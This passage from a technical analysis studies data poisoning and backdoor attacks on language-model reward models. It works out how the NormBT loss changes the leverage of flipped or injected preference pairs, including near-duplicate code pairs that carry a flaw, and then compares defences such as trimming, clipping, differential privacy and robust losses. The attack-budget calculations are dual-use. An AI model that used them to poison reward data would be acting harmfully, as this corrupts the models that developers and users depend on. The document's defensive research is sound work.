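If μ is 4, a pair with a distance of 4 has a weight of 1, as under the ordinary loss. A pair with a distance of 10 has a weight of 0.4, and a pair with a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 8.

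The running average μ corrects for changes in the scale of the distances as the backbone learns. If every distance doubled, a weight of 1 divided by the distance would halve for every pair, and so would the scale of the loss. With μ in the numerator, the weights soon return to their previous values because μ also doubles.

The program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the model could lower its loss on a wrongly ranked pair just by moving the two vectors apart, which would shrink the weight without improving the ranking.

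NormBT redistributes influence between pairs more than it reduces their overall influence. When all pairs have the same prediction error, as they roughly do at the start of training, normalization does not change the average length of their score-head gradients.

### Accuracy on clean data

The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench for two base models and two training sets. Skywork is a curated collection of 80,000 preference pairs.

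| Base model and training data | Average, ordinary loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Unified-Feedback | 75.24 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Skywork | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

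Most of the gain came from Reasoning pairs, whose responses tend to be close together. To check that the gain was not due to chance, Xie and colleagues trained each method five times on a smaller set of 40,000 pairs. Reasoning accuracy rose by 5.2 ± 2.1 points and average accuracy by 1.5 ± 0.6 points.

Normalizing each pair's update reduced accuracy on distant pairs only slightly, if at all. With Llama on Skywork, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.8% on Chat pairs and from 89.9% to 88.8% on Safety pairs. But Chat accuracy rose with gemma on the same data, and the change in Safety accuracy over the five repeated runs was too small to distinguish from zero.

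Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the running average, μ, and divided by the distance alone. For gemma on Unified-Feedback, average accuracy fell to 67.78%, well below that with the ordinary loss, and accuracy on Reasoning fell to 65.04%. The researchers attribute this to the drift in scale. But removing μ also changes the overall size of the updates, so part of the fall may be due to a learning rate that no longer suited them.

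In another test, each reward model selected the best of up to 402 responses to a prompt, and a larger reward model scored the selected response. Models trained with NormBT selected higher-scoring responses than models trained with the ordinary loss.

*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later independent study, found no gain in overall accuracy. It trained reward models based on DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model, on about 100,000 pairs. Averaged over three runs, both losses ranked 74.6% of held-out pairs correctly. Those pairs came from general collections such as UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, so the result is compatible with the gains on Reasoning. It suggests that the benefit depends on how many fine-grained pairs the test contains.

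### A poisoned pair's pull no longer depends on distance

Xie and colleagues did not study attacks, so the effect on leverage has to be inferred from the formula. The simplest case is a score head on a frozen backbone, with ε small enough to ignore. Multiplying a pair's gradient by its weight gives

−μ · (1 − σ(d)) · Δ/‖Δ‖

where Δ is the difference between the two responses' vectors. Δ/‖Δ‖ has length 1, so the gradient's length is μ times the prediction error. Flipping the label doesn't change the distance or the weight, so it shifts the gradient by μ·Δ/‖Δ‖. Every flip shift therefore has the same length, μ, and only the direction differs from pair to pair.

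With μ = 4, the three pairs from the earlier worked example change as follows.

| Pair | Representation distance | Weight | Gradient length, ordinary loss | Gradient length, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, far apart | 10 | 0.4 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Poisoned, close together | 0.5 | 8 | 0.48 | 3.8 |
| Honest, far apart | 10 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

The two poisoned pairs now cause equally large updates, each 20 times as large as the honest pair's.

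Distance still affects how quickly the model learns a pair. One normalized step raises the pair's reward gap in proportion to its distance, rather than its distance squared. If training used each poisoned pair alone at a learning rate of 0.01, the far-apart pair's gap would pass zero after 10 steps instead of 4, and the close pair's after about 200 steps instead of 1,600.

Suppose an attacker controls 1% of the pairs, the average distance is 4, and all errors are equal. Under the ordinary loss, the attacker's pairs account for 2.5% of the total gradient length if their distance is 10, but only 0.125% if it is 0.5. Under NormBT, they account for 1% in both cases.

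Choosing pairs by reward gap also becomes less reliable. Flipping a pair with reward gap d used to push against the learned weights w with a strength of d/‖w‖, and NormBT multiplies this by the pair's weight. If w has length 1, the strength falls from 4 to 1.6 for a pair with a gap of 4 and a distance of 10. It rises from 0.4 to 3.2 for a pair with a gap of 0.4 and a distance of 0.5. A defender who ranks pairs by how much damage a flip could do would therefore have to use the gap divided by the distance.

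NormBT also limits the size of any one pair's score-head gradient to μ. Limiting gradient size is an old defence against poisoning. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that poisoned examples had much longer gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients pointed in different directions. They argue that a general defence must bound the length and reduce the difference in direction. NormBT bounds the length but doesn't change the direction, and a surprising wrong label still produces a gradient close to the limit.

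### The clean pairs change strength too

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the clean pairs that oppose it, and NormBT reweights those too. Suppose that 100 clean pairs all favour one kind of response, their vector differences lie along a single line, and there is no penalty on the model's weights. An attacker injects pairs that point the other way along that line until every reward gap is zero. Every error is then 0.5, so the two sides balance when their total weighted lengths are equal.

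| Distance in the 100 clean pairs | Distance in the injected pairs | Injected pairs needed, ordinary loss | Injected pairs needed, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 100 |

If the two responses are as far apart in the poisoned pairs as in the clean ones, normalization changes nothing, because it scales both kinds of update by the same factor. It protects well when the responses are far apart in the poisoned pairs but close together in the clean ones, as when someone attacks fine distinctions with crude examples. It does harm in the opposite case.

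Under the ordinary loss, an attacker who can write any pair would not choose the middle row, because 100 reversed copies of the clean pairs have the same effect. So in this example, NormBT never reduces the number of pairs that such an attacker needs. It can reduce the number for an attacker who has access only to close pairs, such as an annotator who only compares similar programs.

The comparison changes when the attacker wants to reverse the model's preference rather than only make it indifferent. In the earlier example with 1,000 clean pairs of length 1, the attacker needed 2,718 reversed copies to produce a reward gap of 1 in the opposite direction. NormBT doesn't change this figure, because all the pairs have the same distance.

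Now suppose the injected pairs have a length of only 0.1. When the model reaches the attacker's target, these pairs have a reward gap of 0.1, so their prediction error is still 0.475. Under the ordinary loss, each pair has little effect because it is so short, and the attack takes about 15,400 of them. NormBT removes this disadvantage, so about 1,540 are enough, which is fewer than the roughly 2,600 needed at the most efficient length under the ordinary loss.

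Normalization can help even an attacker who writes the pairs, because it gives full weight to examples that the model never learns confidently. The calculation overstates what the attacker can do, though, because it assumes that a tiny change in the text moves the vector exactly in the direction the attacker wants.

### Recomputing the minimum number of flips

Equal lengths also simplify the bound on label flips. The longest flip shift now has length μ, so the minimum for an exact match is

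‖g†‖ / μ

where g† is the gradient of the *weighted* clean loss at the attacker's target weights. Using the weighted loss matters, because normalization changes the shift the attacker needs as well as the shifts available. If the loss has no penalty on the weights, μ appears in both and cancels.

Three small datasets show how much the result can vary. In each one, the attacker wants the model to give equal rewards along one line, so every error along that line is 0.5.

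| Clean pairs | Minimum flips, ordinary loss | Minimum flips, NormBT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 distant and 100 close pairs along one line, all with labels that agree | 53 | 100 |
| 100 distant pairs along one line, opposed by 90 close pairs | 48 | 5 |
| 100 close pairs along the attacked line, and 100 distant pairs at right angles to it | 3 | 50 |

As before, distant pairs are 10 apart and close pairs are 0.5 apart. When the labels agree, an attacker under the ordinary loss can target the distant pairs, because flipping one has the same effect as flipping 20 close ones. NormBT removes this advantage by normalizing each pair's update, so the attacker has to flip half of all the labels.

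The 100 distant pairs and the 90 close ones have opposing labels, and under the ordinary loss the distant pairs easily outweigh the close ones. NormBT gives every pair equal weight, so the clean model's preference depends on a majority of only ten pairs, and flipping five removes it. Replacing the longest shift with μ but keeping the old g† would give 87 flips for this dataset, wrongly suggesting that NormBT had made the attack harder.

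In the last dataset, the true minimum is 50 under both losses. The ordinary bound is only 3 because it assumes that every flip is as long as the longest one, even though the distant pairs' updates are at right angles to the target. Normalization makes the lengths equal, and the bound is then exact for this dataset. The model is no safer, because the true minimum is still 50.

Equal lengths have a further effect that favours the attacker. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a condition under which the greedy search is certain to find a hidden set of K flips:

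coherence < (shortest shift / longest shift) / (2K − 1)

Normalization leaves coherence unchanged, since coherence depends only on the updates' directions, but it raises the ratio of the shortest update's length to the longest's to 1. At a coherence of 0.01, the condition covers sets of up to two flips when lengths differ twentyfold and up to 50 when they are equal. Real preference data is far more coherent. At 0.263, the lower of the two values measured on Stanford Human Preferences, the condition covers sets of only up to two flips even with equal lengths, so normalization probably helps an attacker little in practice.

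### Triggers and small edits

The weight NormBT gives a pair depends on the distance between its two responses, which both follow the same prompt. If the responses are far apart, the pair gets a low weight even if the trigger barely changes the model's representation.

Normalizing each pair's update should weaken the kind of backdoor Rando and Tramèr studied, because a harmful response and a safer one tend to be far apart. If the poisoned pairs in the earlier two-coordinate example had a weight of 0.4, the attack would take about 535 of them instead of 214, which makes it harder but is only a weak defence.

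Poisoned pairs whose two responses differ by a small edit would gain leverage. The attacker might label a program with a security flaw as better than an otherwise identical safe one, or an answer with one altered figure as better than the correct answer. NormBT is designed to strengthen this kind of pair, and it does so whether or not the label is honest. If few clean pairs with the trigger oppose the attack, almost all the extra weight goes to the poisoned pairs.

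A developer who adopts NormBT to improve a reward model's judgement of code should therefore check the labels on close code pairs more carefully. Without NormBT, a wrong label on such a pair does little damage in a single epoch.

### Near-duplicates and the rest of the network

The derivation becomes less reliable when the backbone also learns. NormBT divides by representation distance, which is the exact sensitivity only for the score head. In the full network, a flip shifts the gradient by

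μ · ‖∇d‖ / ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

in length. If the smoothness assumption described earlier holds, this is between μ and k times μ, so the shifts are no longer equal but still have a limit.

The limit disappears if two responses have nearly the same final vector but affect the backbone differently. Suppose their distance is 0.01, the sensitivity of the whole network is 2, and μ is 4. The weight is then 400, and flipping the label shifts the gradient by 800, compared with 2 under the ordinary loss. The published formula limits the weight only through ε, which Lin and colleagues set to one millionth. Whether text can produce such pairs is unknown. Xie and colleagues measured a strong correlation between distance and sensitivity, which suggests such pairs are rare, but an attacker needs only a few.

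Near-duplicate responses are a problem for NormBT because it strengthens the updates from all close pairs, which the ordinary loss suppresses. Xie and colleagues note that some close pairs contain a hard but real distinction, such as correct code and subtly flawed code, while others contain little information. They warn that data with a lot of noise or many near-duplicates may need careful handling so that the method doesn't amplify the noise. Exact duplicates are harmless because their gradients cancel whatever the weight is.

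Their own training data had some protection against this because it was mostly curated or labelled by people and excluded pairs whose two responses had identical ratings. Excluding those pairs helps against accidental noise, but it would do little against an attacker who supplies the ratings, since a poisoned pair only needs two different ratings to pass.

In ordinary use, honest labeling mistakes may be a bigger problem than attacks. Two similar responses are often hard to rank, and if this makes wrong labels more common among close pairs, NormBT gives more weight to the part of the data with the most errors. NormBT still improved RewardBench results on two fairly clean datasets, so any such harm did not outweigh the benefit there.

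### The effect of weights can fade

All of this assumes that a pair's weight keeps its effect throughout training. Research on other models suggests that it may not. When a model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, its prediction error is roughly e^(−d), so a weight c gives the pair a pull proportional to

c · e^(−d) = e^(−(d − ln c))

A weight of c therefore has the same effect as lowering the pair's reward gap by ln c. In the example with μ = 4, the close pair's weight is 20 times the distant pair's, which is equivalent to a difference of 3 in the reward gap. That difference is large when gaps are around 3 but negligible when they are around 300.

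Gaps grow without limit if a linear model can rank every training pair correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss then turns the weights toward the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible for weights of a given length. Reweighting the pairs doesn't change this direction, because it depends only on where they are.

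The convergence is extremely slow, though, because the gaps grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Raising the smallest gap from 3 to 30 would take roughly 500 billion times as many steps, so the theorem alone is no reason to expect weights to stop mattering in a training run of realistic length.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained deep networks to distinguish cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks strongly favoured the class with more weight. After 1,000 epochs, the share of images they classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. After a majority vote over random starts, models with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, while models with the same weights but different random starts agreed on 78%.

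They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, a task closer to reward modelling. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the image experiment, and the effect again disappeared over many epochs.

The weights above were fixed, but NormBT's change during training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, 2022) extended the theory to changing weights. They proved that, for linear models and very wide networks with a squared loss, weighted and unweighted training produce nearly the same model if the weights settle at positive values and the model fits all the data. NormBT's weights would settle if the distances did, but the Bradley-Terry loss and ordinary fine-tuning don't closely match the other conditions.

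Contradictory labels can stop the weights' effect from fading. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, showed for linear models that weights change only the speed of learning on the part of the data that the model can separate perfectly, but permanently affect the solution on the rest. The injected pairs in the earlier table belong to the rest, because a linear score head can't satisfy pairs that point in opposite directions along the same line. The difference between 2,000 injected pairs and 100 therefore remains however long training continues. A large network that can memorize every pair might separate them, and the weights' effect could then fade.

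Byrd and Lipton found that regularizing with a penalty on the squared length of the model's weights restored some of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Zhai and colleagues proved that a penalty too small to reduce training accuracy much would leave the final model close to one trained without importance weighting. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reports that importance weighting gave larger gains with a loss that falls more slowly at large gaps than the logistic loss does, and that stopping early also helped.

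Reward model training usually stops early. NormBT's accuracy gains came after a single epoch, so its per-pair weights still had an effect when training ended. The derived changes in leverage should therefore apply to a normal run, but they are less certain if a developer trains for many epochs.

Fading would not restore the advantage of distant pairs. The maximum-margin solution depends on the pairs with the smallest gaps, and a pair's gap can't exceed the length of the weights times the distance between its two responses, so close pairs are more likely to determine the solution. An attacker's near-identical pairs could therefore gain high leverage under the ordinary loss too, after long training. In a single epoch, the ordinary loss limits their leverage, and NormBT removes that limit.

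### Tests under noise and attack

Xie and colleagues did not run a poisoning experiment or add wrong labels to their data. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could flip equal numbers of close and distant pairs in the same dataset, matched for reward gap and direction, then train a reward model with each loss and compare how far the attacker's target moves.

The closest published experiment is much milder. Lin and colleagues replaced hard labels with soft targets, which are probabilities between 0.905 and 0.995 that the chosen response is better. They then shuffled these targets among pairs from the same source, so that each pair received one meant for another. Shuffling reduced the average size of the reward gaps on held-out pairs by 7.8 percentage points under the ordinary loss and 6.4 under NormBT, where 100% is the average size in a model trained with ordinary labels. Accuracy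 hardly changed with either loss.

NormBT did slightly better, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 3.3 points. The shuffled targets also never favoured the wrong response, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when an attacker flips labels.

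## Trimming, clipping and robust losses as alternatives

NormBT reduces the influence of pairs whose two responses have distant representations, but it also increases the influence of pairs whose responses are close together. Other defences reduce only the influence of the pairs that could do the most damage. Trimming limits the representation distance, some robust losses limit the prediction error, and clipping each pair's gradient limits the product of the two, which is the pair's leverage. None of these defences checks whether the poisoned pairs all serve the same goal, so a defence that works against one attack can make another more effective.

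### Removing the pairs with the largest flip shifts

A defender using log-linear DPO can compute the length of every pair's flip shift before training, even if an attacker has already flipped some labels. Yang, Xu and Lai base two defences on this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Both need only the dataset and K, the maximum number of flips the defender wants to guard against.

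Trim-K removes the K pairs with the longest flip shifts and trains on the rest. It doesn't try to find the flipped pairs, only those whose flipping would matter most. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair ranked r among the top K a weight of

e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

where τ sets how gentle the reduction is. In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the pair with the longest shift had a weight of 0.09, one in the middle of the top K had 0.30, and the last had almost 1. All other pairs keep a weight of 1.

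### What Trim-K guarantees

The guarantee limits how far the average gradient under the defence can be from that of ordinary DPO on the full clean dataset. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K longest flip shifts, and δ the longest shift among the pairs that remain. For any set of up to K flips, the difference is at most

(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first part is the bias from discarding clean data, and the second is the attack's remaining effect if the attacker flips K of the pairs that are kept.

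Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs have a flip shift of 2, the other 900 have 0.1, and K is 100. With no defence, an attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 0.2. Trim-K cuts the surviving attack to 0.011 but can add a bias of up to 0.21, for a total of 0.22, which is slightly worse than the limit with no defence. The formula above always gives a total higher than that limit, because S/N alone is the most that K flips can do to ordinary DPO.

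The formula assumes the worst-case bias, in which the model is almost completely wrong about every pair the defender discards. If its prediction errors are only about 0.05, discarding the 100 pairs changes the average gradient by about 0.01, and the total is about 0.02. Trimming therefore helps most when the model can learn from the remaining data what it would have learned from the discarded pairs. A defender can't confirm this from the bound, because the exact bias depends on the clean labels.

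Yang, Xu and Lai divide the bound by the curvature of the loss to get a limit on the change in the trained weights. They must assume that the weights stay within a distance R of the reference weights during training, because the curvature of the logistic loss can otherwise shrink toward zero. A penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the reference weights adds λ to the curvature, but it can also increase the bias by as much as λR.

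The guarantee holds even if attackers know the defence, provided they flip no more than K labels. It doesn't cover injected pairs. The proof is for log-linear DPO, but flipping a label also shifts the gradient by a constant in a linear reward model on a frozen backbone.

### When trimming helped and when it hurt

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, represented by fixed vectors from a small text-embedding model. Each attack flipped 30% of the labels, which the researchers call a severe stress test. One attack chose pairs at random, and another chose those with the longest flip shifts. The third used the greedy search described earlier to push the policy as far from its starting point as clean training would, but in the opposite direction.

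The table shows the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean data, measured over 100 candidate responses to each prompt. A divergence of zero would mean that the two policies agree.

| Method | Random flips | Longest flip shifts | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
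| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did best against the attack on the longest shifts, but in that test the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that the defence removes. The remaining damage of 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data, and the researchers measured the same figure when they trimmed a clean dataset.

Against the targeted attack, both defences did worse than ordinary DPO unless they also used the penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point. Trim-K removed 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped pairs, but it also removed 27,768 honest ones, including many of the strongest. The share of flipped labels fell only from 30% to 25%. The penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it by a further 9%, so most of the protection came from the penalty. Its drawback is that, with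 no attack, it moved the policy 0.069 away from the one that ordinary DPO learned.

The researchers also compared Trim-K with removing the same number of pairs at random, using the penalty in both cases. Trim-K did better against the targeted attack and the attack on the longest shifts, but worse on clean data and against random flips. Distance gives honest pairs leverage too, so discarding distant honest pairs harms the reward model more than discarding average ones.

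A smaller experiment repeated the targeted attack on three datasets, with 6,000 training pairs from each. UltraFeedback-Binarized contains preferences derived from AI ratings. These divergences are calculated over only two responses per prompt, so they can't be compared with those in the previous table.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
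|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback-Binarized | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback-Binarized | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, no version of trimming clearly beat ordinary DPO on any dataset, and the penalty did more harm than the attack. Most of the attacks described earlier poison 5% of the data or less, so this is the more relevant result for many defenders. However, the divergence measures the average change in the policy. An attack that promotes one response or plants a backdoor could succeed while barely changing that average, and the experiments don't show whether trimming would stop it.

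### Choosing K without knowing the budget

The guarantee holds only if K is at least the number of flips, but setting K too high makes the defender discard clean data. When Yang, Xu and Lai set K to 48,000 on a clean dataset, Trim-K moved the policy by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007, so Soft-Trim-K is safer for a defender who is unsure of the number of flips.

They also flipped 20% of the labels in each of the three smaller datasets and tried values of K from 0% to 32% of the data. They chose the value that brought the policy closest to the clean one on held-out pairs. The best K for Trim-K was zero in eight of nine runs without the penalty and 32% in eight of nine with it. Neither is close to the true 20%, so tuning K doesn't reveal how many labels an attacker flipped. A real defender also has no clean policy to compare against.

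The defence has been tested only on a small scale with a policy that isn't log-linear, a network with eight hidden units on top of fixed vectors. In such a policy, the flip shifts change during training. With 30% of labels flipped, the average divergence was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recomputing the shifts every 500 steps lowered the divergence for the combination to 0.106. The network is much simpler than a language model whose backbone is also trained.

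### How few outliers can break an ordinary fit

A few extreme points of the kind Pregibon warned about can ruin a logistic fit. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that adding 2m well-chosen outliers to a clean dataset of any size can bring all the slopes arbitrarily close to zero, where m is the number of explanatory variables. For a score head on vectors of 768 numbers, 2m is 1,536 pairs.

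The proof places two observations with opposite outcomes at the same distant point along each axis. Unless the slopes are close to zero, at least one of these observations has a very large loss. Shrinking the slopes toward zero can therefore lower the total loss, even though it worsens the fit to the clean data.

A single distant pair can do similar damage along one line. Suppose 1,000 clean pairs have vector differences of length 1, and 80% of their labels favour one kind of response. Without an attack, the model learns a reward gap of 1.39. Adding one pair that points the other way lowers the gap to 1.32 if its length is 10, to 0.85 if it is 100, and to almost exactly zero if it is 1,000. The added pair can't push the gap much below zero, because the model would then predict that pair's label correctly and its error on the pair would shrink.

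Croux and colleagues found that the most harmful points have both an extreme position and a label that contradicts the model. A distant point with the expected label does almost no harm, which agrees with the product of error and distance derived earlier. They also warn that it is hard to notice when the slopes collapse toward zero, because the standard errors don't become very large as they do when the slopes become infinite.

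The theorem requires outliers that can be arbitrarily far away, but a reward model can limit that distance. Cho and Sun (2026) note in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* that transformers already stabilize the scale of their vectors, and that an explicit final normalization can guarantee a maximum length L. The vectors for any two responses are then at most 2L apart. This rules out unlimited distances but still allows the differences in distance found in ordinary preference data.

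### Bounding error and distance separately

The bounded-influence estimators mentioned earlier keep all or most of the data. Cantoni and Ronchetti (2001), in *Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Models*, use the Mallows type, which limits the error and the position separately. Applied to a preference pair to which the model gives a probability p = σ(d), their formula makes the pair's pull on the score head

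v · ψ(r) · √(p(1 − p)) · Δ, where r = (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p))

The prediction error in units of its standard deviation is r. The function ψ leaves r unchanged up to a limit c and holds it at c beyond that. The weight v depends only on the position of Δ. With v = 1 and no limit on r, the pull is the ordinary (1 − p)Δ. With v = 1 and c = 1.2, the factor multiplying Δ stays at 0.50 for a pair with a reward gap of 0, but falls from 0.95 to 0.26 for a pair with a gap of −3. The formula omits a correction term that keeps the estimate accurate on clean data.

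A simple choice for the weight is v = √(1 − h), where h is the pair's hat value from ordinary linear regression and doesn't depend on the labels. This weight never exceeds 1, so it reduces the influence of distant or isolated pairs without increasing that of close ones. It is quite mild, since a pair's hat value must reach 0.75 before its weight falls to one half.

Cantoni and Ronchetti caution that weights based on hat values don't protect against many outliers. Similar outliers can lower one another's hat values. If 200 poisoned pairs have the same vector difference, none can have a hat value above 1/200, so each keeps a weight of at least 0.997. The weights are therefore a poor defence against a few hundred pairs with the same trigger.

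One remedy is to measure each point's distance relative to the spread of the data, estimated without the most extreme points. Croux and colleagues gave zero weight to points beyond a cutoff distance. When they added 11 distant, mislabelled observations to samples of 100, the ordinary estimates became badly biased, while the weighted ones stayed almost unbiased. Without outliers, the weighted estimates were only slightly less precise than the ordinary ones.

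Cantoni and Ronchetti also mention weighting each point by the inverse of this robust distance. Without an upper limit, that would give the closest pairs extra weight, as NormBT does. A developer who wants only the protection could cap NormBT's weight at 1, so that pairs closer than average keep their ordinary weight. The cap would also remove the extra weight that probably produced NormBT's gains on Reasoning pairs.

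Both statistical papers used only a few explanatory variables, whereas a score head can have thousands, and the spread of the data is much harder to estimate in so many dimensions. The weights would also reduce the influence of honest pairs about unusual subjects, where the reward model has little other data to learn from.

### Clipping each pair's gradient

Unlike the batch-level clipping described earlier, per-example clipping acts before the program averages the batch, so it can shrink some pairs' contributions more than others. It replaces each pair's gradient g with

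g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

so no pair contributes a gradient longer than C. An injected pair can then change the sum by at most C, and a label flip by at most 2C. If the program clips the gradient of the whole network, these limits also hold for near-duplicate responses that affect the backbone strongly, a case in which NormBT could greatly increase the update.

The table shows the length of the score-head gradient under each rule for the three pairs from the earlier worked example. The weights use an average distance of 4, and the clipping threshold is 1.

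| Pair | Ordinary loss | NormBT | NormBT's weight capped at 1 | Per-example clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, far apart | 9.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Poisoned, close together | 0.48 | 3.8 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Honest, far apart | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

Clipping leaves the honest pair's influence unchanged because its prediction error is small, while the two distance weights reduce that influence. But clipping weakens honest pairs with surprising labels, and the model may need those pairs to correct a mistake. Cho and Sun point out that frequent clipping biases the average gradient.

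Clipping also takes a lot of computation for large models. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that modern training programs split the model and its gradients across many processors and have no built-in way to handle one example's gradient. Its method avoids this problem by rescaling each pair's loss, as NormBT does. Rescaling the loss could also clip the score head's gradient exactly, because the error and distance that determine that gradient's length are available once the model has scored the responses. It would only approximate clipping for the rest of the network.

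### What differential privacy adds

Differentially private training uses random noise to hide whether any one record was in the data. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a norm of at most C, then adds noise proportional to C. It satisfies a slightly weaker definition, which allows a small probability of failure.

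Differential privacy limits the effect of any single record, so it also limits poisoning. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved that an attacker who changes k records can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by at most e^(kε). Suppose clean training has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a certain behaviour. At ε = 0.5, the strictest setting in Cho and Sun's synthetic experiments, the bound no longer limits that probability once 14 records are poisoned, because e^7 is more than 1,000. For the bound to limit it with 212 poisoned records, the smallest number that Rando and Tramèr used to corrupt a reward model, ε would have to be below about 0.033.

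Such strong privacy might not reduce a simple reward model's accuracy much. In Cho and Sun's theory for a linear head on a frozen backbone, privacy is the main source of error only with fewer than about 1/ε² pairs, or about 900 at ε = 0.033. But this estimate leaves out constants and logarithmic factors that could be large.

Cho and Sun recommend setting the clipping threshold so high that clipping rarely happens and relying on the noise for privacy. That avoids bias, but a distant poisoned pair keeps its full advantage over a close one. To reduce that advantage, a defender has to set the threshold low enough to clip the longest gradients.

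The guarantee for a private reward model also covers anything computed from the reward model without further use of the preference data, including a language model trained with it. The guarantee no longer covers the language model if the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning, because those prompts are part of the preference data.

The attackers in Ma and colleagues' experiments knew the training data and everything about the private procedure except the random noise values. They succeeded once they could alter enough records, although the private models resisted better than the theory guarantees. These experiments used two simpler ways of adding noise than DP-SGD. Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD and found that it reduced the damage from attacks on overall accuracy. It also helped against targeted attacks that used a single poisoned example, and it increased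 the number of poisoned examples that larger targeted attacks needed. It failed against one very strong attack on overall accuracy, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic. Neither study used preference data.

### Losses that expect wrong labels

Robust losses change how strongly a pair pulls at each reward gap. Most start from an assumed probability ρ that a label is wrong. Label smoothing, or conservative DPO, trains on a mixture of the label and its opposite:

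(1 − ρ) · L(d) + ρ · L(−d), where L(d) = −log σ(d)

This lowers the factor in front of Δ from 1 − σ(d) to 1 − σ(d) − ρ, so the model stops widening the gap once it gives the label a probability of 1 − ρ. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) reports that the same loss improved reward models trained on noisy data. That work's own loss corrects the average effect of random flips by subtracting the opposite label's loss instead of adding it:

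[(1 − ρ) · L(d) − ρ · L(−d)] / (1 − 2ρ)

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability ρ differ from pair to pair and trains on the probability of seeing the recorded label, allowing for a flip. This multiplies each pair's ordinary gradient by (1 − 2ρ)p/((1 − 2ρ)p + ρ), where p is the probability the model gives the recorded label before accounting for flips. The factor approaches zero when the model is confident that the label is wrong.

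The table gives the factor in front of Δ for each loss when ρ is 0.1.

| Loss | Gap of 3 | Gap of 0 | Gap of −3 | Flip shift for a pair with a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Label smoothing | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Correction for random flips | 0.17 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| Flip probability for each pair | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Only the last loss greatly reduces the influence of a label to which the model assigns low probability. Label smoothing reduces every flip shift by the same factor, including those of pairs that have little effect. The correction for random flips lengthens every flip shift, but it also subtracts the total shift expected from random flips, so those flips do less damage. If an attacker chooses the flips, the correction multiplies the difference between their total shift and the expected one by 1/(1 − 2ρ), which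 is 2.5 at ρ = 0.3.

Yang, Xu and Lai tested this correction and three other losses in their main experiment. DR-DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. WDPO and KLDPO are designed for preferences that shift between groups or over time. The table shows the divergence from the clean policy when each attack flips 30% of the labels.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Longest flip shifts | Targeted flips |
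|---|---|---|---|---|
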